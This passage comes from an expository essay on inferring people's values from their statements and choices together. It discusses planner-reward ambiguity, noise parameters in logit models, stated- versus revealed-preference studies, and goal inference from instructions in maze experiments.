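In the sensible account of the woman in the café, she values tea more in the evening, wants to tell her friend so, and succeeds, but then orders coffee. She is like the man who values the sword, says so honestly, and presses the iPhone button. In this account, q is not equal to a. If we insist that q = a, we have to conclude that she either lied to her friend or tried to lie and failed.

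Yet a single planner produces both her remark and her order, and it counts anything that happens hours later at a quarter of its value. This discounting distorts her order, because the sleepless night comes later, but not her answer to her friend, because any benefit of answering comes at once. So the same fault can be present when a person speaks and when they act, yet make only their actions worse. The condition q = a is therefore stronger than the idea that motivated it. To apply that idea to a real person, an observer has to describe the fault itself and work out whether it would make their words, their choices or both worse.

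If we drop the condition, however, we have to consider some strange rival explanations. Suppose the man presses the sword button and says that he prefers the sword. He might want the iPhone, press the wrong button out of perversity, and then lie about it successfully. His planner would be competent in speech and perverse in action, but because his lie matches his choice, he would look like an honest man who wants a sword.

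Armstrong recognised that with two decisions, we have to consider planners that are rational about one and anti-rational about the other. He answered that these planners are more complex, so a preference for simplicity now counts against them, especially if we repeat variants of the experiment. If the man's statements are always true and his choices keep matching them, he is most likely rational. Armstrong then doubted this conclusion, mainly because whether an expression of regret is genuine depends on the context.

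Simplicity does count against the split planner. A program for it needs separate settings for speech and other acts, and a rule for telling them apart. The rule is hard to write because many acts are both. The woman, for example, orders her coffee by asking for it. Or suppose the man receives whichever gift he names. If naming a gift counts as speech, the split planner has him name the iPhone, which he secretly wants, and this reveals the split. If it counts as action, the planner has him name the sword, against his own preference, and the split stays hidden. Every borderline case needs a decision, and each decision makes the program a little longer.

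Repetition is less decisive than Armstrong's remark might suggest. It counts strongly against a planner whose competence changes from one occasion to the next. If the man faces twenty different pairs of gifts, a planner that acts well for some and perversely for others, in no particular pattern, takes about twenty extra bits to describe, which makes it about a million times less probable at the outset than a planner that always acts well. But a planner that always speaks well and always acts perversely needs the same extra description after twenty trials as after one, and it predicts agreement every time, so more trials of the same kind don't change its odds.

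Rohin Shah, who has tried to learn planners from behaviour, met a similar difficulty. In a podcast interview, Filan (2020) asked him what it means for someone to use "the same" planner in different environments. Shah said he couldn't define it formally. A planner with the rule "in this environment do one thing, in that environment do another" would technically still be a single planner. He meant that a simple or reasonable planner works across all the environments. He thought some reliance on simplicity was unavoidable, since without it we couldn't even rule out that the sun will go out tomorrow.

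Simplicity does not always favour the sensible account, though. When words and choices disagree and we trust the words, one explanation is that the person speaks well and acts badly, and the other is that they do everything perversely and wanted to lie. The first is the sensible account of the woman's evening coffee, but simplicity would count against it if we had to describe her with these signs. We also cannot use simplicity to choose between the two explanations that a shared planner leaves, because a pair and its sign flip are about equally complex, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

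### Learning her planner where she talks

An observer who trusts what someone says about one part of their life can use it to interpret another part that the person never discusses. In the first part, the observer knows the person's values and sees their choices, and so can learn how the planner turns values into choices. If the planner works the same way in the second part, the observer can infer the person's values there from their choices. With the four signs, a true statement and a choice give a = A·U, and then r = a·A for any later choice. This works even for someone perverse, because an observer who knows that they always press the wrong button can tell what they want as easily as if they always pressed the right one.

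When the fault is less extreme, the procedure gives a range for its size. Suppose the woman truthfully tells us that coffee is worth 0.5 to her, tea 0.2 and a sleepless night −0.8. (People don't usually give numbers, but they do say roughly how much they mind things.) Suppose we also know that her only fault is to multiply the value of anything that happens hours later by some number k. She orders coffee in the evening, so 0.5 − 0.8k must be more than 0.2, and k is less than 0.375. On another evening the café has only a poorer coffee, which she says is worth 0.35 to her, and she orders tea. So 0.35 − 0.8k is less than 0.2, and k is more than 0.1875. The range therefore includes a quarter, the value used earlier.

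Now we see her start another episode of a television series at midnight, which will lose her as much sleep as the coffee does. She has never said anything about television. An observer who assumed she was rational would conclude that the episode is worth more than 0.8 to her, and so worth the lost sleep. An observer who has learned her planner would conclude only that it is worth more than 0.8k, a threshold between 0.15 and 0.3. She may love the series, or she may be giving the lost sleep too little weight, as she does with coffee. The observer should find out more before offering her the next episode.

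Besides her honesty, the example assumes that the observer knew what kind of fault to look for and that her fault was the same in front of the television as in the café. The last assumption is needed because having one planner for words and choices does not guarantee that she has one planner for coffee and television.

### An early test

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a machine could learn the planner without anyone specifying which faults to look for. In some tasks, the researchers gave the machine the true rewards, which is the information that trusted statements would supply, although the experiments involved no speech.

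An observer who assumes the wrong fault may infer the wrong values. For example, a graduate student might start a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and miss the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who looks for impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

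The tasks took place in simulated mazes of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares carried a reward or a penalty, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. The demonstrators were twelve programs, five of which had faults modelled on human ones. The first planned to walk to a large reward but took a smaller one on the way. The second predicted that it would do this, so it took a longer and more dangerous route that avoided the smaller reward. The third considered only nearby rewards. The fourth overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and the fifth underestimated this. A sixth program was optimal, and the other six were noisy versions of these.

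Shah and colleagues modeled the planner as a neural network that takes a maze and a reward function and returns a policy. They trained it on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then froze it. For each of 1,000 further mazes, they adjusted a guess at the reward function until the frozen network reproduced what the demonstrator did. They scored each guess by having an optimal planner pursue the guessed reward and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward the planner collected. They compared these scores with those from networks trained to imitate an optimal demonstrator or a noisy but otherwise rational one, and from networks that learned the planner and the rewards together.

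| Where the planner came from | Average score over the twelve demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Learned from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed to be noisy but otherwise rational | 79.7% |
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Learned together with the rewards, from an arbitrary start | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows the ambiguity of the first theorem in practice. Shah and colleagues point out that requiring the same planner in every maze doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the sign-flipped pair also meets that requirement. They started from an optimal planner to build in the assumption that demonstrators are roughly competent. Without that start, the network found a planner and rewards that together fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were no better than random. In the interview with Filan, Shah explained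 that rewards and penalties in the mazes roughly balanced, so pursuing a random reward function should earn about nothing.

The failed version, which had the arbitrary start, was nevertheless the best at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls and tested how well each network predicted what the demonstrator would do in the new layout. For the optimal demonstrator, the failed version was right 72.4 per cent of the time, against 62.0 per cent for the version that had learned from known rewards. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the one that captured almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

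The benefit of learning the planner varied. For the noisy version of the demonstrator that gives in to temptation, the learned planner scored 98.5 per cent, while assuming noise alone gave 77.3 per cent. But for demonstrators without noise, it beat the assumption of optimality in only two of six cases. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a demonstrator that eventually reaches the best square reveals that square's location, even if it takes a foolish route, and knowing the location is enough to do well in these mazes.

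The network was also a poor planner. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose from 86.9 to 98.1 per cent. The exact calculation beat the learned planner for all six noiseless demonstrators, including the five whose faults it ignored, but its score fell to 8.7 per cent for a demonstrator whose only fault was noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate network far outweighed the gain from learning the biases, and that observers would need some built-in knowledge of human faults for now.

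By 2020 Shah had more sympathy for the simple noisy model. He told Filan that a model of a person mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, which the noisy model does. He thought it would probably still go wrong when people make systematic mistakes, as it does with the evening coffee.

### Later attempts

More recent results suggest that the weak scores came from the network rather than from the idea of using known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* reran the maze experiments thirty times with the same number of known-reward mazes, but used a network that infers rewards directly from a demonstrator's policy, without learning a planner. For all twelve demonstrators, its scores were close to the maximum and at least as high as those of the method that learns a planner first. The paper conjectures that the older method lost accuracy twice,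 first in approximating the demonstrator and then in working backwards from that approximation to the rewards.

The same paper includes a test with a nearly anti-rational demonstrator. In a simulated task, a robot arm should reach a target, but in each demonstration it circles a point on the opposite side of the workspace. After training on 1,280 tasks with known rewards, the system inferred the targets well enough to score 0.93, where 0 means staying as far from the target as at the start and 1 means being at the target throughout. A robot trained on the true reward scored 0.96. Three standard imitation methods scored below zero, meaning that the arm was on average farther from the target than at the start. The system did worse with mostly random demonstrations, because random movements carry less information than reliably wrong ones.

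A known bias can reveal values that a rational person's choices would not. *Human irrationality* (2021), unlike most work on the subject, treats biases as a possible advantage. It gives the example of someone near a hole with two rewards in reach. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so we can't learn their preference from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

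All this depends on tasks with known rewards. Sometimes common sense is enough to identify the rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* mentions earlier work that estimated a driver's skill by assuming that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. If someone prefers a ticket to nothing, two tickets should be worth exactly twice as much as one, because they double the chance of winning. He noted that this works only while there are tickets left to give. Most of what people care about can't be measured in such a convenient unit, so the observer has to rely on what they say.

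In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) took a more direct approach by giving people goals to pursue. They estimated only one feature of the planner, the *noise parameter* β, which measures how reliably a person picks the better option. (This is unrelated to the β in Armstrong's example.) Seven people each worked with five reward functions in a simulated maze. For each reward function, the researchers estimated a person's β from the other four, then used that estimate to infer the fifth from the person's behaviour. When people demonstrated routes themselves, this gave better results than the usual practice of setting β to 1.

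Whether an estimate of a person's reliability carries over to new goals depends on the fault in their planning. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that a short-sighted person looked about equally reliable whatever the rewards were, so the estimate transferred well, but an over-optimistic person's apparent reliability varied with the rewards. Even a stable estimate was sometimes useless, because a very short-sighted person behaved much the same under many different reward functions. The researchers also doubted how often people who are given a goal will pursue it as if it were their own.

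A planner learned in one setting may mislead in another for other reasons too. Shah and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that people plan the same way across variations of one task, but likely that their biases differ between tasks, because they use rules of thumb specific to each subject. People also improve with practice, but earlier work on modelling human feedback treats a person's policy as fixed, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes. Even with a correct planner, several reward functions fit the evidence, and they may recommend different behaviour in a new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes averaging over them instead of planning for the worst case.

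The study by Ghosal and colleagues also bears on whether words and choices have the same strengths and faults. Seven people demonstrated routes, and they also compared pairs of routes and said which was better. They were almost perfect at recognising the better route but much less reliable at following a good one, even though they had the same goals in both tasks. The researchers had deliberately made the controls slippery, so we can't infer much about ordinary life from the size of this gap.

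## What can agreement measure when people are noisy?

In the example of the sword and the iPhone, the man either always did what served him best or always did the opposite. Real people usually pick the option they value more, and they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. If we replace the perverse planners with noisy ones, words and choices can agree to different degrees. An observer can then estimate how reliable a person's statements are relative to their choices, and can sometimes check whether the same values explain both.

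The usual noisy planner is the *logit* model. A person chooses between A and B, which are worth V(A) and V(B) to her, and the probability that she chooses A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(A) − V(B)))).

Here β is the noise parameter. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the better option. The formula is simpler in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B:

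ln(P(A)/P(B)) = β(V(A) − V(B)).

### Noise and the strength of a preference

At lunchtime the woman in the café can drink coffee without losing sleep. Suppose she orders coffee on 73 per cent of days and tea on the rest. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, so the log-odds, which equal β times the difference in value, are about 1. β could be 1 and coffee worth 1 more to her than tea, or β could be 10 and coffee worth only 0.1 more. Her orders would look the same whether she had a strong preference and chose carelessly or had a weak one and chose carefully. Watching her for longer would give a more precise estimate of the product, but would never separate β from the difference in value.

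Researchers get around this by choosing a unit. In *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*, Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999) fix the amount of randomness and measure values relative to it. Ghosal and colleagues instead fix the overall size of the reward function. Under either convention, we still don't know how much the woman cares about her lunch. The same problem arises when we compare people. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* reports an argument that much of the apparent variation in what people value is a matter of scale, with all of one person's weights larger than another's by the same factor. The person with larger weights may choose less randomly or care more about everything.

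Noise reveals the relative strength of one person's preferences. Suppose that on days when the café has run out of tea, the woman orders coffee rather than juice 88 per cent of the time. The log-odds are then 2, so if β is the same on both kinds of day, her preference for coffee over juice is twice as strong as her preference for coffee over tea. If she never made mistakes, she would order coffee every time in both cases, and we couldn't tell which preference was stronger. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove more generally that, with unlimited data, logit-noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward function than perfect comparisons, which show only the order of the options.

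This result depends heavily on the form of the noise, as they point out. If the woman always knew which drink she wanted but said the wrong word 12 per cent of the time, her log-odds would be 2 for every pair of drinks, however strongly she preferred one to the other. The logit formula is also only an approximation for real people. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data generated with the standard noise models.

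### How reliable her words are compared with her choices

Now suppose a friend asks the woman on many occasions which drink she would pick for lunch, coffee or tea, and she names coffee 88 per cent of the time. (This is how often she gives that answer. If she said "I order coffee on 88 per cent of days", she would just be making a wrong forecast.) The log-odds of her answers are 2, and those of her orders are 1. Write β_s for the noise parameter of her statements, β_c for that of her choices, and D for how much more she values coffee than tea. If the same D lies behind both, then

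β_c·D = 1 and β_s·D = 2, so β_s/β_c = 2.

The difference in value cancels, so her words are twice as reliable as her orders, meaning that the same preference produces log-odds twice as large in her words as in her orders. We couldn't learn this from either one alone.

An observer can use the ratio to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Suppose we know the size of the gap between coffee and tea but not which she prefers. Each order of coffee multiplies the odds that she prefers coffee by about 2.7, and each answer naming coffee multiplies them by the square of that factor, about 7.4. One answer naming coffee therefore exactly offsets two orders of tea.

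But the ratio doesn't tell us the size of D. Coffee may be worth 1 more to her than tea, with noise parameters of 1 and 2, or 0.1 more, with noise parameters of 10 and 20. We can tell which drink she prefers only by assuming that β is positive. If we allow negative values, D could be −1 with noise parameters of −1 and −2. She would then prefer tea, and usually get both her order and her answer wrong. This is the noisy counterpart of the sign flip that remained in the table of signs even with a shared planner.

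The ratio also depends on what she is trying to do when she speaks. She names the drink she values less 12 per cent of the time, which violates the true-statement assumption. The calculation instead relies on the honest-intent assumption that she is trying to name the drink she prefers and her errors are random. If she also wanted to please a friend who loves coffee, naming coffee would be worth more to her. That motive could double the difference in value between her two possible answers and produce log-odds of 2, even if she spoke no more reliably than she ordered. With only one pair of drinks, the data can't distinguish a more reliable speaker from one with an extra motive.

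### Testing for common values

An observer can test whether a person's statements and choices reflect the same values if the options differ in several ways. Suppose the woman chooses among cafés that differ in coffee quality (in stars), price (in pounds), and whether they have a quiet table. Let her value for a café be the sum of these attributes, each multiplied by a weight. We can estimate each weight multiplied by β_c from her choices, and each weight multiplied by β_s from her statements. If the weights are the same, the ratio of the two estimates should be the same for every attribute.

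| | One more star | A quiet table | One more pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her choices | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Statements that pass | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Statements that fail | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.6 |

The statements in the middle row are all twice the choices, so common values and a noise ratio of 2 explain them. In the bottom row, the multiples are 2, 2 and 4, which no single noise ratio can produce. K attributes give K multiples. The observer needs one of them to estimate the noise ratio, which leaves K − 1 tests of common values. With only one attribute, or a single comparison between coffee and tea, the observer can't test for common values.

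We can also state the test in terms of trade-offs, which don't depend on noise because dividing one weight by another cancels β. The woman's choices imply that she would pay 1.0/0.4 = £2.50 for an extra star. The statements that pass imply the same amount, while those that fail imply only 2.0/1.6 = £1.25. We can't tell from the failure alone what has gone wrong. She may exaggerate her dislike of high prices when she talks, or give prices too little attention when she chooses. If the noise ratio is really 4, she may instead be understating how much she cares about quality and quiet.

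Weights estimated from real data never match exactly. The usual procedure is to fit the data twice, once with separate weights for words and choices, and once with a single set of weights and a free noise ratio. The second fit is always at least slightly worse. If words and choices reflect the same values, twice the drop in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom in large samples, so the observer can calculate how likely a drop at least that large would be.

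The woman's words and choices can pass the test even if the inferred weights are not her values. Suppose the weights that reflect her values are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.8, but she gives prices half the attention they deserve, both when choosing a café and when answering questions. Her choices will then produce the top row of the table, and if she speaks twice as reliably as she acts, her statements will produce the middle one. They will pass the test, and the observer will conclude that a star is worth £2.50 to her when it is worth £1.25. The same would happen if she discounted the coming night's sleep both in what she said and in what she ordered. More data would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. A shared planner makes such errors more likely, because a fault that affects both words and choices can distort them in the same way.

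### Rail passengers

Economists developed these methods to predict demand for things that people can't yet buy. Besides revealed preference data, they use *stated preference* data, which are people's answers to hypothetical questions. In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa proposed fitting the two together while allowing for bias and random error in the answers. Bhat and Castelar list this paper and a 1993 paper by Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere among the early examples of using both kinds of data. Swait and Louviere's test first checks whether the weights are equal while letting the noise differ. It then checks whether the noise is equal too, but only if the weights pass.

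One early application was for a railway considering better carriages. In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada surveyed passengers on a route where the train takes two to three hours and a bus or car takes four to six. They recorded how each passenger had travelled and asked them to rank train, bus and car under several scenarios, such as faster trains or more trains with the better carriages. Their joint model used 255 real choices and 434 hypothetical ones. It gave travel time and cost the same weights in both sets of choices, but allowed the overall attractiveness of each form of transport to differ between them.

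The estimated noise ratio was 1.33, which would make statements a third more reliable than choices, but it was not significantly different from 1. The paper doesn't report a test of whether statements and choices share the same weights, but its published results allow a rough one. The separate models have log-likelihoods of −149.25 and −271.18, and the joint model has one of −427.59, so forcing the weights to be the same lowers the total log-likelihood by 7.16. Four weights are common to both sources and the joint model also estimates the noise ratio, so the test has three degrees of freedom. Twice the drop is about 14.3, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about once in 400 times if the weights were the same.

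The weights for business trips show why the noise ratio is hard to interpret when the test fails.

| Business trips | From choices | From statements | Statements ÷ choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more hour of travel | −0.458 | −0.370 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 yen more in cost | −0.300 | −0.887 | 3.0 |
| Implied value of an hour | About 1,500 yen | About 400 yen | |

People's statements were slightly less reliable than their choices when judged by travel time, but three times as reliable when judged by cost. A single ratio of 1.33 is a compromise between figures like these and doesn't measure anyone's reliability. Perhaps people care less about cost on real business trips because their employers pay.

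This rejection is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the weights are very imprecise. The hypothetical choices came from at most 114 people, who each answered up to four questions, so treating the answers as independent exaggerates the evidence. The actual choices also came from passengers on all three forms of transport, while Morikawa and colleagues used only the hypothetical answers of bus and car passengers, because they wanted to know who would switch to rail. The test may have detected a difference between these groups rather than between what people said and what they did.

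Other applications have found mixed evidence that choices and statements reflect the same preferences. Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams (1992), in *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities*, studied how people choose places for outdoor recreation. The weights from choices and statements looked different when estimated separately, but seemed similar once the model allowed for different amounts of noise. Azevedo, Herriges and Kling (2000), in *Ask a Hypothetical Question, Get a Valuable Answer?*, surveyed 6,000 Iowa residents about trips to wetlands. They compared the number of trips people had taken with the number they said they would have taken at a higher cost, and consistently rejected the hypothesis that both reflected the same preferences.

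Azevedo and colleagues emphasise that economists interpret such a rejection differently. Many would blame the survey, because people may ignore their budgets when a question is hypothetical. But an economist who trusts surveys could instead blame the behavioural data, which include the researcher's guess at how much an hour spent driving to a wetland costs the visitor.

### What counts as noise

In these studies, noise includes everything that affects a choice but is missing from the researcher's data. Some of it is human error, and the rest is good reasons that the researcher didn't record. For example, a passenger may take the bus because a friend is on it, but in the model, that choice looks like a mistake.

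A difference in noise between words and choices may therefore reflect how much the researcher knows about each. Brownstone and colleagues' study of car buyers is an extreme case. In their survey, people chose among hypothetical vehicles described in detail and were told to assume the vehicles were otherwise identical. For real purchases, the researchers sorted all new and used vehicles into 689 categories and assigned approximate prices and features to each. Even if people were equally careful in both settings, the real purchases would look noisier. The observer must describe the options equally well in both cases before a high β for statements counts as evidence that a person speaks more reliably than they act.

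It can also be hard to tell a difference in noise from a difference in values. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe models in which groups of people share the same preferences but differ in how randomly they choose. They also cite Hess and Rose's warning that researchers who let both noise and preferences vary between people may not be able to tell from the data which of the two varies.

### Measuring β separately for each kind of feedback

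Researchers can measure β directly by giving people a known goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did. If one option in a game is worth one point more than another and a player picks it 73 per cent of the time, β is 1 per point. Ghosal and colleagues measured β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops (a person deciding where to halt a robot along its planned route). They expected the noise to differ because some kinds of feedback are harder to give than others.

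In their simulations, a route crosses a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares, and a reward function gives a value to each of four colours. For each kind of feedback, a simulated person responded five times under each of four known reward functions. The researchers found the β that made these twenty responses most probable, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five more responses. The average error in β was between 0.05 and 0.06. When the feedback was very noisy, using the estimated β gave much better inferences than assuming β was 1, and about the same results as using the true β.

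Fitting β also helped when the errors were not random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrations by someone who was short-sighted and paid too much attention to the most intense moments of an experience. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than acting at random. Assuming β was 1 gave a regret of 0.37, fitting β reduced it to 0.11, and an exact model of both biases reduced it to 0.05. A lower β makes the robot less confident in feedback distorted by these biases, even though it doesn't describe the biases correctly.

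Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the woman prefers coffee to tea by 1 but orders tea by mistake. An observer who assumes β is 1 will treat the order as 2.7 to 1 evidence that she prefers tea by 1. If the observer assumes β is 5, the evidence becomes 148 to 1, and recovering from a second slip will take far more coffee orders. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a mistaken choice, given the person's true reward function, falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. But if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best explanations whatever β the observer assumes.

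The value of β also affects which questions are worth asking. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons only when the person was reliable. A reliable person's demonstration reveals more because they choose it from every possible route instead of two. An unreliable person often demonstrates a route that reveals little about their values, whereas a robot can ask them to compare two routes chosen so that either answer would be informative. In the study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each reward function, fitting β was especially helpful when the robot could decide which kind of feedback to request.

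This method measures β per point of the assigned reward, so it does not show how strongly people hold their own values. To use that β elsewhere, an observer has to know how many points the person's own goals are worth. Ghosal and colleagues did not face this problem because they gave all their reward functions the same overall size. Outside the laboratory, a person may care far more about their health, or far less about lunch, than about a game. An observer can avoid the problem by measuring two noise parameters in the same game and using their ratio, because the size of a point cancels. But the ratio must still be the same when the person pursues their own goals.

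### What a second source adds

Skalse and colleagues define a source's ambiguity by which reward functions it can't distinguish, even with unlimited data. They prove that combining two sources, such as statements and choices, leaves strictly less ambiguity than either alone when each distinguishes some pair of reward functions that the other doesn't. This follows almost directly from the definition, so the important question is how often real sources complement each other in this way. They found that most of the sources they studied have similar kinds of ambiguity when the environment stays the same.

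Statements and choices both leave the strength of a preference ambiguous. If we double all of the woman's values and halve both β_s and β_c, the probabilities of her statements and choices stay exactly the same. Skalse and colleagues' theorems about logit choices take β as given, so this ambiguity doesn't appear in them. An observer who has to estimate β faces it in addition to the other ambiguities, and combining statements with choices doesn't resolve it.

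Speech is more useful when it covers situations that a person's life doesn't include. Faster transport usually costs more, so travellers' choices may not show whether they care about time or money. Morikawa and colleagues point out that a survey can vary time and cost independently, and can ask about trains that don't exist yet. Such questions effectively add what Skalse and colleagues call new environments, which they identify as a promising way to reduce ambiguity. But where only the statements provide information, there are no choices to test them against.

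Recent work in machine learning uses more kinds of feedback but still relies on assumptions about noise. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) represents each piece of feedback as the set of reward functions consistent with it, and adds a new kind of feedback in which a person says which of two other agents behaves better. If the person misspeaks once, an observer who treats the judgement as certain rules out the person's true reward function, whereas an observer who uses the logit formula only considers it less probable.

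*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) combines comparisons with the reasons people give for them. The reasons could provide the complementary information the theorem requires. If the woman picks a café that is both cheaper and quieter, her choice doesn't show which attribute mattered, but her explanation "because it's cheaper" does, if it's true.

*MAVRL* (2026) learns from several kinds of feedback at once, and its simulated people have separate noise parameters (β) for comparisons and demonstrations. The two parameters are not directly comparable, because β multiplies a route's average reward per step in comparisons but the total value of everything that follows an action in demonstrations. A person with the same β for both would not be equally reliable in both, so an observer who wants to compare the noise in words and actions first has to measure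 the values behind them in the same units.

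## How do working systems infer goals from speech and action together?

Researchers have built several systems that infer what a person wants from their words and actions together. Each relies on an assumption about how the person's words depend on their values. Designers usually build this assumption into the part of the program that calculates the probability of an utterance, so that is the part to examine when judging what a system's success shows.

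### One plan behind words and actions

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) models a person and a robot working together in a maze. The person's goal is to pick up one of the four coloured gems in the maze. Doors block some routes, and each opens only with a key of the same colour. The robot can't pick up gems, but it can fetch keys, open doors and hand things over. At the start, the person gives the robot an instruction, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" An observer who hears this and watches the moves has to work out which gem the person wants.

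A goal is a simple reward function that gives a reward for reaching one outcome, minus a penalty for the actions taken to get there. The model has four parts.

- **The goal.** Each of the four gems is equally likely at first, so the prior probability P(g) is one quarter.
- **The joint plan.** For each goal g there is a policy π_g for the person and the robot together, as if a single mind controlled both. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(−C/T), where C is the cost of the cheapest way to reach the goal that begins with that action. T is the reciprocal of the noise parameter β, so a higher T means more mistakes.
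- **The instruction.** The program works out what the team would do if T were zero, that is, without any mistakes. It drops ordinary steps and keeps the actions that matter to the robot, such as handing over a key. GPT-3, an early large language model, then estimates how likely a person would be to express those actions in the sentence the observer heard. Its prompt includes seven examples.
- **The actions.** The person and the robot take turns, and their moves follow the noisy plan.

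The observer combines these using Bayes' rule. If u is the instruction and a₁ to a_t are the moves so far, then

P(g | u, a₁, …, a_t) ∝ P(g) · P(u | π_g) · P(a₁ | π_g) · … · P(a_t | π_g).

Suppose the person's goal can only be the red gem or the blue gem. The person asks for the blue key, then takes a few steps that fit the red gem slightly better.

| | Red gem | Blue gem |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
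| Probability of the instruction | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the steps | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.025 | 0.090 |
| Posterior probability | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The steps alone would have made the red gem 63 per cent likely. But the instruction favours blue by 6 to 1 and the steps favour red by only 5 to 3, so blue ends up ahead by 18 to 5. (A language model gives any exact sentence a far lower probability than 0.6, but only the ratio between the goals matters.)

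### What the instructions added

Ying and colleagues designed six mazes and 20 short scenes, each a series of moves with an instruction at the start. They showed animations of the scenes to 120 people in the United States, half of whom also saw the instructions. Each person watched ten scenes and, at four or five points in each, selected every gem they thought was likely to be the goal. They could earn a bonus for well-calibrated answers.

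When both the model and the people had the instructions, the model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with the people's average judgements. When neither had them, the correlation was 0.92. When only the people had them, it was 0.87.

In one scene, the person could reach the green gem without help. The red gem was nearer to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems were nearer to a blue one. When the person asked the robot to unlock the blue door, the yellow and blue gems were the participants' top guesses and the model's top predictions for the goal before anyone had moved. Without the instruction, all four gems looked about equally likely. Participants who saw only the moves still considered green possible after the robot picked up the blue key, and their guesses matched the other participants' only when it unlocked the door.

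The averages over all 20 scenes show the same pattern.

| Probability given to the true goal | Before any move | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Instructions made the inference much faster but hardly changed its final result. They usually narrowed four gems to one or two, and the later moves were needed to identify the right one.

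The correlation is good evidence that the model interprets such scenes as people do. It is weaker evidence that the model or the participants would be right about a real person's goals, because the characters in the scenes had no real goals. The researchers chose the gem, generated the moves with a planning program, edited some by hand, and wrote a sensible instruction to match. The participants also had to assume that the person in the scene was sincere and roughly competent, as the coffee drinker's friends do when they call her evening order a lapse.

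Ying and colleagues also fitted T to the participants' guesses. They tried values from 1/16 to 16 and used 1, which gave the best overall match. T therefore measures how many mistakes observers expect people to make, rather than how many people make.

### Where the model assumes its answer

The model can identify a goal because it excludes degenerate explanations in advance. Each of its hypotheses is that the team wants a particular one of four gems. The possibilities that the person wants nothing, or wants to avoid the blue gem, have a prior probability of zero, so no evidence can make them more likely.

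T is also always positive. A negative T would make the team prefer worse routes to better ones, as a perverse planner does. Because T is fixed, the observer never has to separate noise from the strength of a preference, which it couldn't do from behaviour alone.

The model links words to values by assuming that the person knows the best plan and that their instruction sincerely describes part of it. It also assumes that mistakes happen only when the team carries the plan out. Words and actions therefore share a goal and a plan but not the errors, whereas under the shared planner assumption the same faults affect both. The noise parameter β is infinite for the plan behind the instruction and 1 for the moves. So an observer who uses this model can't discover that a person speaks more reliably than they act, because that is built into the model.

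This suits the woman in the café, who goes wrong only when she orders, but not someone who is mistaken about what they need. Ying and colleagues describe their model of speech as "overly rational", since real speakers may forget to mention a key or describe a plan that isn't the best one. They also noticed that unusual behaviour, such as standing idle for a few extra turns, could make the inference less accurate.

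Reversing the assumption shows how much it contributes. If the person always described the plan for the other gem, the two probabilities of the instruction would swap. The products would be 0.15 for red and 0.015 for blue, so the same sentence and the same steps would make the red gem 91 per cent likely. Some models allow for deceptive speakers, but this one gives them zero probability. Adding them would be hard because the model treats the person and the robot as sharing a single mind, which leaves nobody to deceive. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it is odd for such a team to talk at all, but they defend the single mind as a simplification that avoids modelling what each partner thinks the other is thinking.

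### Helping before the goal is certain

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant built on the same structure. CLIPS observes a person's actions and one or more instructions, and then has to help.

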